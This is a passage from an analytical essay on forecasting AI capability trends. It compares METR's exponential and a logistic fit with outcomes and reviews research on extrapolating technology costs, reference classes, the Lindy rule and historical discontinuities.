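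Ge and colleagues do not give a ceiling, but it can be estimated, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. The models released just before and after June 2025, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of roughly 90 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes. Refitting the curve to the same horizons with the inflection point set at June 2025 gives about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

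The logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But scoring both curves in minutes favours the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised squared errors in logarithms. The logistic curve also has an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

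The logistic curve fits badly on a logarithmic scale. The refitted version gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second, while METR measured about five minutes and 2 seconds, respectively. A logarithmic scale is better here because errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizons. The choice of scale may also partly explain why METR found an inflection point far in the future when it tried a logistic curve in its 2025 paper.

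Ge and colleagues also propose a mechanism in which an AI model's capability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. When they fit this version to METR's data, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for the basic models and in June 2026 for reasoning.

They support the idea with a theorem about k S-curves multiplied together, with inflection points spaced α apart (α must be at least 2):

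f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Long before its inflection point, each factor grows exponentially at a rate of 1, so the product at first grows at a rate of k. After its inflection point, a factor levels off near 1 and contributes almost no further growth, so the growth rate of the product falls from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and eventually to zero. Between the first and last inflection points, f(x) is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which on a logarithmic chart is a parabola that flattens towards its top. After the last inflection point, f(x) is at least a quarter of its maximum.

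This describes a long slowdown, not an exponential that suddenly stops. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1, so the doubling time rises by 50% and then doubles. METR's doubling times, however, became shorter. A product of S-curves can only match that if new technologies join it along the way, as reasoning did in 2024. Ge and colleagues accept that their forecast depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives, and leave that question to others.

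### How the two forecasts did

Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper by Ge and colleagues, so neither they nor METR used it in their original fits. We can test the 2025 exponential by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025 and doubling it every 207 days.

| Forecast for February 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025 | About 180 minutes |
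| Exponential from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 207 days | About 190 minutes |
| Exponential from Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 89 days | About 570 minutes |
| **METR's estimate for Opus 4.6** | **719 minutes** |
| METR's lowest estimate, without public tasks and corrected for noise | 309 minutes |

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, puts the logistic forecast first in a "hall of fame" of slowdowns that people predicted too early. The criticism is fair, but the 2025 exponential gave almost the same forecast, and both were too low by a factor of nearly four.

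The logistic curve's failure is harder to correct, because its ceiling is about three and a half hours and Opus 4.6's horizon was 12. The website Globaia gives METR's figure for April 2026 as roughly 17 hours. That is above the 16 hours that METR considers reliable, but it is nearly five times the ceiling. The old and new tasks are not quite comparable, so the ceiling may need to be raised. If it rises by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it becomes nearly five and a half hours, which is slightly above METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 but far below 17 hours.

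The exponential forecast is too low even with generous assumptions. A doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of METR's 2025 interval, gives about 250 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is below even METR's lowest estimate of 309. Growth from 60 minutes to 719 in just under a year means a doubling about every 97 days, and growth to 309 would mean one about every 146 days. Horizons were also growing faster than forecast before Opus 4.6. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), said that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, while a 207-day doubling time would have produced growth of about 2.5-fold.

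The 89-day trend came closest, but METR published it only days before Opus 4.6 appeared. Predicting one step ahead is much easier than forecasting a year in advance.

These results rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours and make a constant doubling time of 207 days very unlikely, but they don't rule out every S-curve. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, a model at a third of the ceiling would still appear to be on an exponential. Even a ceiling of 36 hours would have been hard to detect from Opus 4.6's result, and a ceiling of several months would have been impossible to detect. The results also don't show that growth is superexponential, because a single increase in the growth rate during 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, would have produced the same two misses.

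### Comparing curves by their predictions

A fairer way to choose between curves is to repeat this kind of test many times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI progress. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest AI models and used it to predict the following months, with the main test covering six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process.

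On the first three measures, growth sped up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This supports the idea that the 2024 acceleration included a jump as well as a steeper slope.

However, Epoch chose that split after seeing what reasoning models could do. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for them. Several accelerating curves also predicted each measure about as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not identify a precise growth rate. Six months is a short test for curves that differ mainly in later years.

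WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch says has not been a focus of recent training. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The acceleration may be smaller for work that is harder to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could also have gone undetected.

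When the data can't separate the curves, Alexander suggests using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. But by his own wording, the trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. If that was Epoch's break of April 2024, the trend was about two and a half years old in late 2026, and the same formula gives a 44% chance of another change within two years, which could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

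## How well have past extrapolations of technology trends done?

METR's exponential and the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues both proved far too low within a year, but two forecasts of one series are a small sample. Researchers have tested extrapolation on a much larger scale by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then, as Epoch did with its eight curves. Repeating this for every possible starting year and dozens of technologies produces thousands of forecasts with known results.

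### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly figures on the production and inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 products, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used the data to test six formulas from the literature. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another is Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

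| Formula | What the cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, somewhat worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
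| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecast errors |

The two formulas that combine two causes did badly, as flexible curves tend to when there are few data points. Nordhaus's did so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

The choice among the remaining formulas made little difference. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict.

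Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five. Their forecast for the first year is far below the last recorded cost. A shortage of materials had recently pushed costs above the trend line they drew through the whole history, and their method assumes that costs return to that line at once.

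### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start each forecast from the latest cost instead. They treat cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it takes a step of about the same percentage every year, plus a random shock that never wears off. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost, μ the drift and n the shock:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + nₜ₊₁

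The shocks are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of K. Forecasters don't know μ, so they estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times this estimate to the latest value of y. The result can be wrong for two reasons, a wrong estimate of the drift and new shocks:

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + sum of the next τ shocks

An average of m independent shocks has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the first term has a variance of K²τ²/m. The second term adds up τ independent shocks and has a variance of K²τ. The first term comes from past shocks and the second from future ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

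variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15. With ten past yearly changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10), or 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.67. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of e^0.67, or about two.

Suppose a solar module costs $1 and its price has been falling by about 10% a year. The central forecast for its price in ten years is 37 cents, with about a two-in-three chance that it will be between 19 and 72 cents and a 95% chance that it will be between 10 cents and $1.37. Even if nothing about the process changes, there is a 7% chance that the price will not have fallen at all.

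The same calculation shows when a trend forecast should beat the simplest alternative, a forecast that the cost will not change. The no-change forecast ignores the drift, so its average squared error is μ²τ² + K²τ. The trend forecast does better at any horizon if μ² is greater than K²/m. For solar modules, where μ is −0.10, three yearly changes are enough to meet this condition. The table gives the typical (root mean square) errors as factors.

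| Years ahead | Trend from 10 yearly changes | Trend from 30 yearly changes | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

Over one year, a trend forecast is hardly better than no forecast, because the random change in costs is larger than the year's progress. Its advantage grows over longer periods, provided that costs follow a random walk with constant drift.

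### The results for 53 technologies

To test this, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, such as crude oil and nuclear power. This choice probably favours extrapolation. They then made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data (five yearly changes).

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correlation between neighbouring years and chose its strength to match the errors. In the solar example, this correction raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 2.0 to 2.4.

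Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too high or too low. Beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted, though far fewer data series are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

Using more history made the forecasts better, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in most detail. This is evidence that the rates of progress were fairly stable, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had changed often.

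Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. This relationship implies that a ten-year forecast based on ten yearly changes is typically wrong by about four years of progress, whether costs fall by 10% or 40% a year. The cost of a fast-improving technology changes by a large factor in four years, but that accuracy may be enough for someone who only wants to know roughly when a product will become affordable.

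### Does it help to know future production?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of the same technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons. The Wright's law forecasts used the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Production had usually grown exponentially as well, so both laws gave nearly the same forecasts. Wright's law should have an advantage when production speeds up or slows down, because it takes production into account.

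Lafond and colleagues estimated that the price of solar modules fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production kept growing at its past rate of about 37% a year, both laws implied that prices would fall by about 11% a year.

If a government speeds up production, the forecast under Moore's law stays the same, but under Wright's law costs fall faster, provided that production causes the fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Faster production growth also makes the Wright's law forecast less certain. In their formula, the part of the variance that comes from estimating the trend grows with the square of the ratio of future to past production growth. If cumulative production grows twice as fast as before (in logarithms), the typical error in the ten-year solar example rises from a factor of 2.0 to 2.9.

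### When progress comes in steps

The tests so far all concern costs. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested performance instead and reached a much less favourable conclusion about exponentials. They tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer displays, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, using a single measure such as lumens per watt for lamps. They fitted several models to the early data and used them to predict the last five years.

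Their own model, Step And Wait, assumes that a technology's performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. One part of the model predicts the size of the next jump and another predicts the wait before it. Both use the technology's own history and the typical pattern of the other technologies.

| Model | Median error, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 1.22 |
| No change | 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | 1.31 |
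| Exponential | 1.57 |

The exponential did worst of the four models, and assuming no progress at all did better than either smooth curve. For example, the top speed of copper data cables stayed the same throughout the test period, so Step And Wait was exactly right, while a version of the exponential that also used data on competing technologies was too high by a factor of about 2.5. No model did well on every technology, and for LED lamps all of them were wrong by a factor of at least three.

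Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalise. They are right about its familiar rate, since almost all of the technologies improved more slowly than a doubling every 18 months. It is less clear that they have shown that exponential forecasts fail in general. They tested one five-year period per technology, with the same final years for most of them, whereas the cost studies used every possible starting year. Five years is also short for technologies that improve in infrequent steps, and their model put the average wait for a step at five years or more for about half of the technologies. Over twenty years, several steps would occur and a no-change forecast would probably do much worse.

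How well an extrapolation does also depends on the measure of progress. The best product on the market can keep the same performance for years while its price continues to fall, and Sood and colleagues did not include prices.

### Trends that stopped and trends that did not

The error formula assumes that the drift and the size of the shocks stay the same, so it does not cover a change in the process itself, such as a physical limit or the end of a subsidy. Farmer and Lafond argue that this is less serious than it sounds, because trends did break in their data and the errors they measured already include the effects. That is a fair defence of the average forecast, but a weaker one for a technology with an unusually smooth record, because its estimated K is small and its forecast range is narrow.

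In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24. If the decline stopped completely, the cost ten years later would be about 150 times the forecast. For a trend estimated from ten yearly changes, that is an error of 4.7 standard deviations, which should practically never happen. If the price of solar modules stopped falling, the error would be only 1.5 standard deviations, because that price has been so erratic relative to its average decline.

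The stall in processor clock speed in 2004 was a stop of this kind. Only two years earlier, the chip industry's own planning document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, had projected further growth. Rieber and her colleague attribute the stall to physics, so one might have expected the engineers who knew the devices best to predict it.

But extrapolating the same chips' transistor counts would have worked well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors' transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from the following four years were within the range they had predicted.

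Solar power is the best-known case of the opposite mistake. A chart that Scott Alexander discusses on Astral Codex Ten shows that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, repeatedly forecast in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* that construction of new solar capacity would level off, but it kept growing. He finds the same pattern in how the United Nations made projections for countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly predicting that the decline would slow.

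Plain extrapolation has overestimated solar power's growth. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar's past growth and found that it would supply 20% of all energy use by 2027. They compared this with one of the Agency's optimistic scenarios, in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar is still nowhere near 20% of the world's energy use. Farmer and Lafond gave no error range for this forecast, and they had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

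Someone who predicts every year that a trend is about to flatten will be wrong every year until it does, while someone who predicts that it will continue is wrong only when the forecast period includes the end of the trend. If a trend lasts 30 years, a person who predicts each year that it will continue for another ten will be right for the first 20 years and increasingly wrong for the last ten. So extrapolation is the better forecast in most years, but it fails when a change of course matters most.

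### Extrapolation and expert judgement

Experts can know things that a trend line leaves out, such as an approaching physical limit, but they also have interests to protect and tend to copy each other. Farmer and Lafond cite expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Costs in their nuclear data were rising, so even a crude extrapolation would have got the direction right. They also note that individual experts gave rather narrow ranges for the future cost of solar electricity compared with the range Farmer and Lafond gave for solar modules.

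According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2021 study made a more direct comparison. It compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against what happened. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts erred in the other direction, so forecasters can't correct extrapolations by subtracting a fixed bias.

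Experts have also underestimated progress in AI. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. METR's 2025 exponential trend was also too low, so the experts' error is not yet evidence that a trend line would have done better.

### How far ahead does extrapolation work?

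Extrapolating the cost of a technology that has improved steadily works best about five to ten years ahead. Over a single year, it is barely better than assuming no change. At five years it is clearly better, at least in the random-walk calculation, and the hindcasts show no significant bias up to 11 years. Between 11 and 20 years, the forecasts are somewhat optimistic and the range is wide, but a no-change forecast should do much worse. There is very little evidence beyond 20 years.

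Exponential extrapolation was less accurate than a no-change forecast at predicting the performance of the best available product over one to five years, and none of these studies tested it over longer periods. This matters for AI because METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both track the best models rather than the cost of a fixed task. They also rise in steps, when a developer releases a stronger model. But AI releases are far more frequent than the steps in most of the markets that Sood and colleagues studied, so a no-change forecast would have done very badly on either measure since 2024.

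The length of the record also limits how far a trend can be extrapolated. In the error formula, the two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that point most of the expected error comes from not knowing the growth rate. Forecasters who believe that AI progress has followed its present trend only since the spring of 2024 reach that point about two and a half years ahead. Those who use the whole record since 2019 can forecast further ahead, but they have to assume that the growth rate did not change in 2024. Evidence from both METR and Epoch suggests that it did.

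## Which past trends are comparable, and how often did they flatten or jump?

A few years of data are weak evidence about where a trend will go next, so forecasters also look at how similar trends turned out. Deciding which trends are similar is hard because a single case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that every major theory of probability faces this problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

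An AI trend has several possible reference classes, since it could count as a trend in software, computing, record performance or inventions generally. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep this problem small for someone who predicts many cases at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Farmer and Lafond could check thousands of cost forecasts against what happened, whereas a forecaster of AI progress has only one case.

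### How common is chip-like speed?

Collections of technology trends over-represent successful technologies, because a usable series requires decades of measurement and few people keep measuring a product that failed. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report that reliable measurements exist for about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Software and clinical medicine have hardly any such measurements. Researchers sometimes also leave out technologies that have not clearly improved, as Farmer and Lafond did. So a base rate from such a collection describes successful technologies that someone thought worth measuring.

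To fill the gap, Singh and colleagues sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains. A domain is a set of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Singh and colleagues identified each domain by finding patents that share a category in both the American and the international classification.

They then calculated how central each patent is in the network of citations, meaning how often it lies on a path that connects other patents, and adjusted the result for the patent's age and field. Among the 30 technologies with known rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. This gave them a formula for the rest:

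k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

X is the average centrality of a domain's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is the domain's estimated rate of improvement. The full formula includes a small statistical correction. A domain with an X of 0.5 improves by about 15% a year, and each additional 0.1 in X nearly doubles the rate.

Most domains improve slowly. More than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, so they need at least five and a half years to double their performance, and 82.7% improve by less than 25%. Candles improve by 2.8% a year, drugs by 7.1% and batteries by 13.3%. Computer chips improve by 36.5% a year, doubling their performance every 1.9 years, and only 201 of the 1,757 domains improve faster.

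Those 201 domains are concentrated in computing and communications, where 106 of 174 domains improve faster than chips. Algorithms are another possible class. A study described in MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve* grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem and tracked how quickly the best guaranteed running time fell.

| Reference class | Share that improve about as fast as chips or faster |
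|---|---|
| All patent domains | 11% |
| Patent domains outside computing and communications | 6% |
| Algorithm families, on large problems | 43% |
| Patent domains in computing and communications | 61% |

Improvement as fast as that of computer chips is rare among inventions in general but usual in computing. Predicting it for AI therefore requires strong evidence if AI is compared with all inventions, and less if it is compared only with computing.

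The fastest rates are the least trustworthy because all of the top 20 domains involve software, where there are almost no measurements to check the formula against. Managing networks of client and server computers comes first at 229% a year, which would be a nearly tenfold annual improvement. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that a different domain leads in the published version of the study, at 216%. The formula is also based on 30 technologies from the biased collections it was meant to replace, and centrality explains only about two-thirds of the differences between their rates.

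Patent data also have a survivorship problem. Singh and colleagues discarded every group with fewer than 100 patents, which removed over 11,000 groups holding about 2% of all patents. Many of these groups were probably just odd combinations of categories, but some would be technologies that inventors soon abandoned.

If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows at 193% a year on the same scale, a rate that only about eight of the domains reach. These rates are hard to compare because a time horizon is a label for task difficulty, and nobody has put the performance of client and server networks in comparable units.

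### Airspeed and the S-curve slogan

The record speed for aircraft rose for decades and then flattened. It went from about 30 miles an hour in 1903, with the Wright brothers' Flyer, to nearly 2,200 miles (about 3,500 kilometres) an hour in 1976, doubling about every 12 years on average. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, divides the rise into three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. By his account, the last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 2,200 miles an hour, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for a successor.

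The airspeed record rose faster shortly before it stopped rising. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological trends by an AI forecasting project, found that the record rose by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956. That year a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the average gain then increased to 129 miles an hour each year. At that pace, the record would have risen by more than 6,000 miles an hour between 1976 and 2026, but it did not change in that time.

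Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves describe single components, product generations or companies, while the record for a whole technology keeps growing exponentially. They cite optical lithography, a method of making chips, where an apparent flattening did not last. Individual aircraft engines fit their account, but the airspeed record for all aircraft has been flat for half a century. Treating propeller planes and jets as separate technologies does not remove the conflict, because each of them flattened as well.

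Top speed flattened for vehicles with a pilot on board, but it kept growing if the class is widened to include missiles. In 1957, nineteen years before the last aircraft speed record, the Soviet Union tested a missile that travelled at about 10,000 knots, more than five times as fast as that record.

People who expect AI progress to slow often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. Alexander agrees, since no physical process grows forever, but replies that we can't use this rule to predict when growth will level off. He compares it to an epidemic, which must level off because it runs out of people to infect. Someone who knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when that will happen, but the rule includes neither number. The early part of the growth curve isn't enough to estimate the date either.

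### The Lindy rule

Alexander's default for a trend whose causes are a mystery is Lindy's law, and the formula behind it takes one assumption. Suppose that a trend lasts T years in total and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that is already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within s more years if T is less than t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The probability of that is

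1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean remaining life under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last for an enormously long time. Alexander's statement that a trend continues "on average" for as long as it already has is therefore true only of the median.

The answer depends on when the trend began, and several dates are defensible for AI. Moore described the growth of chips in 1965, Alexander starts in 2019, and Epoch estimates that the pace last changed in 2024. The table gives the number of whole years from each date to 2026.

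| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 61 years | 3% | 14% | 2087 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 83% | 2028 |

The rule gives an exact number for each starting date but doesn't help with choosing the date, so the reference-class problem remains. Someone who treats AI as the latest stage of computing gets a chance of 3%, and someone who starts with reasoning models gets 50%.

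Alexander thinks anyone who denies that AI will reach some alarming level should either present a model of the process or accept the rule's default. This is a fair demand for forecasts two years ahead, at least for a trend dated from 2019. Under the same default, the trend is more likely than not to change within ten years, so the rule gives little support for extrapolating that far.

The rule also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, which is doubtful. People take an interest in a trend after it has produced impressive results, which could be late in its life. In 1976 the airspeed trend was 73 years old, and under the rule it had less than a 3% chance of ending within two years, yet it ended that year. One miss doesn't refute the rule, since a miss like this should happen about 3% of the time. But an engineer who understood the limits of the engines could have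 made a better prediction, as Alexander points out.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts studied how often technology jumps, to help judge whether AI might. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and calls those of 100 years or more large.

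Estimating the earlier rate takes some judgement. In the method AI Impacts (2019) describes, researchers look at the data up to each point and decide whether growth has been linear or exponential and whether a new, faster period has begun. They then take the average rate between the first and last points of that period. A point far above the line is not very surprising where the earlier data are sparse or erratic, so researchers also decide whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend.

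The size of a jump can depend enormously on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over about a thousand years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times TNT.

Nuclear weapons raised the figure from 2 to 4,500. If the earlier growth was exponential, with two doublings in a thousand years, that increase equals another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress. If the growth was linear, at 1.5 units per thousand years, it equals three million years. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years, close to the exponential figure. Nuclear weapons were far ahead of the trend on either assumption, but whether a smaller advance counts as a jump could depend on which one is used.

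### The ten clearest jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Twenty of the trends had at least one. Many of the jumps broke from trends too irregular to extrapolate confidently, and only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
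| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
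| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Before 1858 a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours and failed after about a month. By Grace's calculation, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. So the jump of 2,085 years applies to short messages, and for long ones there may have been no progress. AI Impacts also multiplied the amount of information a medium can carry by the distance it can carry it. On that measure, it found no jump of even ten years across all telecommunications since 1840.

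Nuclear weapons also stand out for their explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they produced explosions more cheaply.

Some of these jumps came from gradual progress that passed a threshold. Aircraft got faster and flew further for years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could cross the ocean. Grace notes that the Wright Flyer's top speed was close to the average speed of the fastest liner six years later, so even with enough range it would not have been much faster than the ships. By 1919, when a modified bomber could make the crossing, aircraft were about four times as fast as ships.

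Missiles were bound to cause a jump in the transatlantic speed record, because an unpowered object has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, far faster than the fastest aircraft. Someone who had followed the range and speed of rockets could have forecast the jump, although the transatlantic record showed no sign of it.

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither jumped. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 photo-labelling contest and started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier contest results. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart.

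The AlexNet result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the earlier contest results covered just two years. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them much harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. For a technology that improves by 10% a year, ten years of progress is an improvement of about 2.6 times. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, so ten years of progress is about 28 doublings, or a factor of about 250 million. A new model with a horizon 100 times longer than predicted would be only 2.4 years ahead of the trend, so a ten-year threshold would miss nearly anything people would call a jump in AI.

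### What the counts can support

AI Impacts found at least one large and robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%. It treats this share as something like an upper bound for technology trends as a whole, because it searched specifically for abrupt progress. It collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and looking for steep graphs in image searches, then investigated the more promising ones.

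The ten events aren't independent evidence either. Four of them come from three closely related measures of the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, which caused a jump in ship size, also laid the second telegraph cable.

Even within this collection, the base rate depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per data point. Large, robust jumps occurred about once in a thousand years per trend, which would make the chance about 1% over the next decade. They also made up 1.4% of new data points. The Epoch Capabilities Index had 17 record-setting models in about four years, or some 42 per decade. If each record has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 45%. Neither figure is a sensible forecast for AI, since a 100-year jump would take about 280 doublings of the time horizon.

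The number of jumps also depends on the curve used as the trend. Between 1637 and 1876 the largest class of Royal Navy warships had eleven jumps of more than ten years on one measure of size and six on another, which together make up almost a fifth of the 88 jumps. But ship sizes rose more like a hyperbola than an exponential, and against a hyperbolic trend AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in either measure of warship size. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbolic trend instead of 400.

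The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, so a lead of 11 or 13 years was about the largest possible for a ship launched in 1858. The curve's smoothness therefore gives little assurance against surprises. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

Grace also found that growth is often faster after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those fifteen, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the new ceramics of the 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

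Rapid progress can also be short-lived. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders more than doubled the record height for a building, to 146.5 metres, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Can a smooth curve always be found afterwards?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the economy through a steep but continuous rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expects a sudden break. The two argued about this at length in an online chat in 2021, after Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds".

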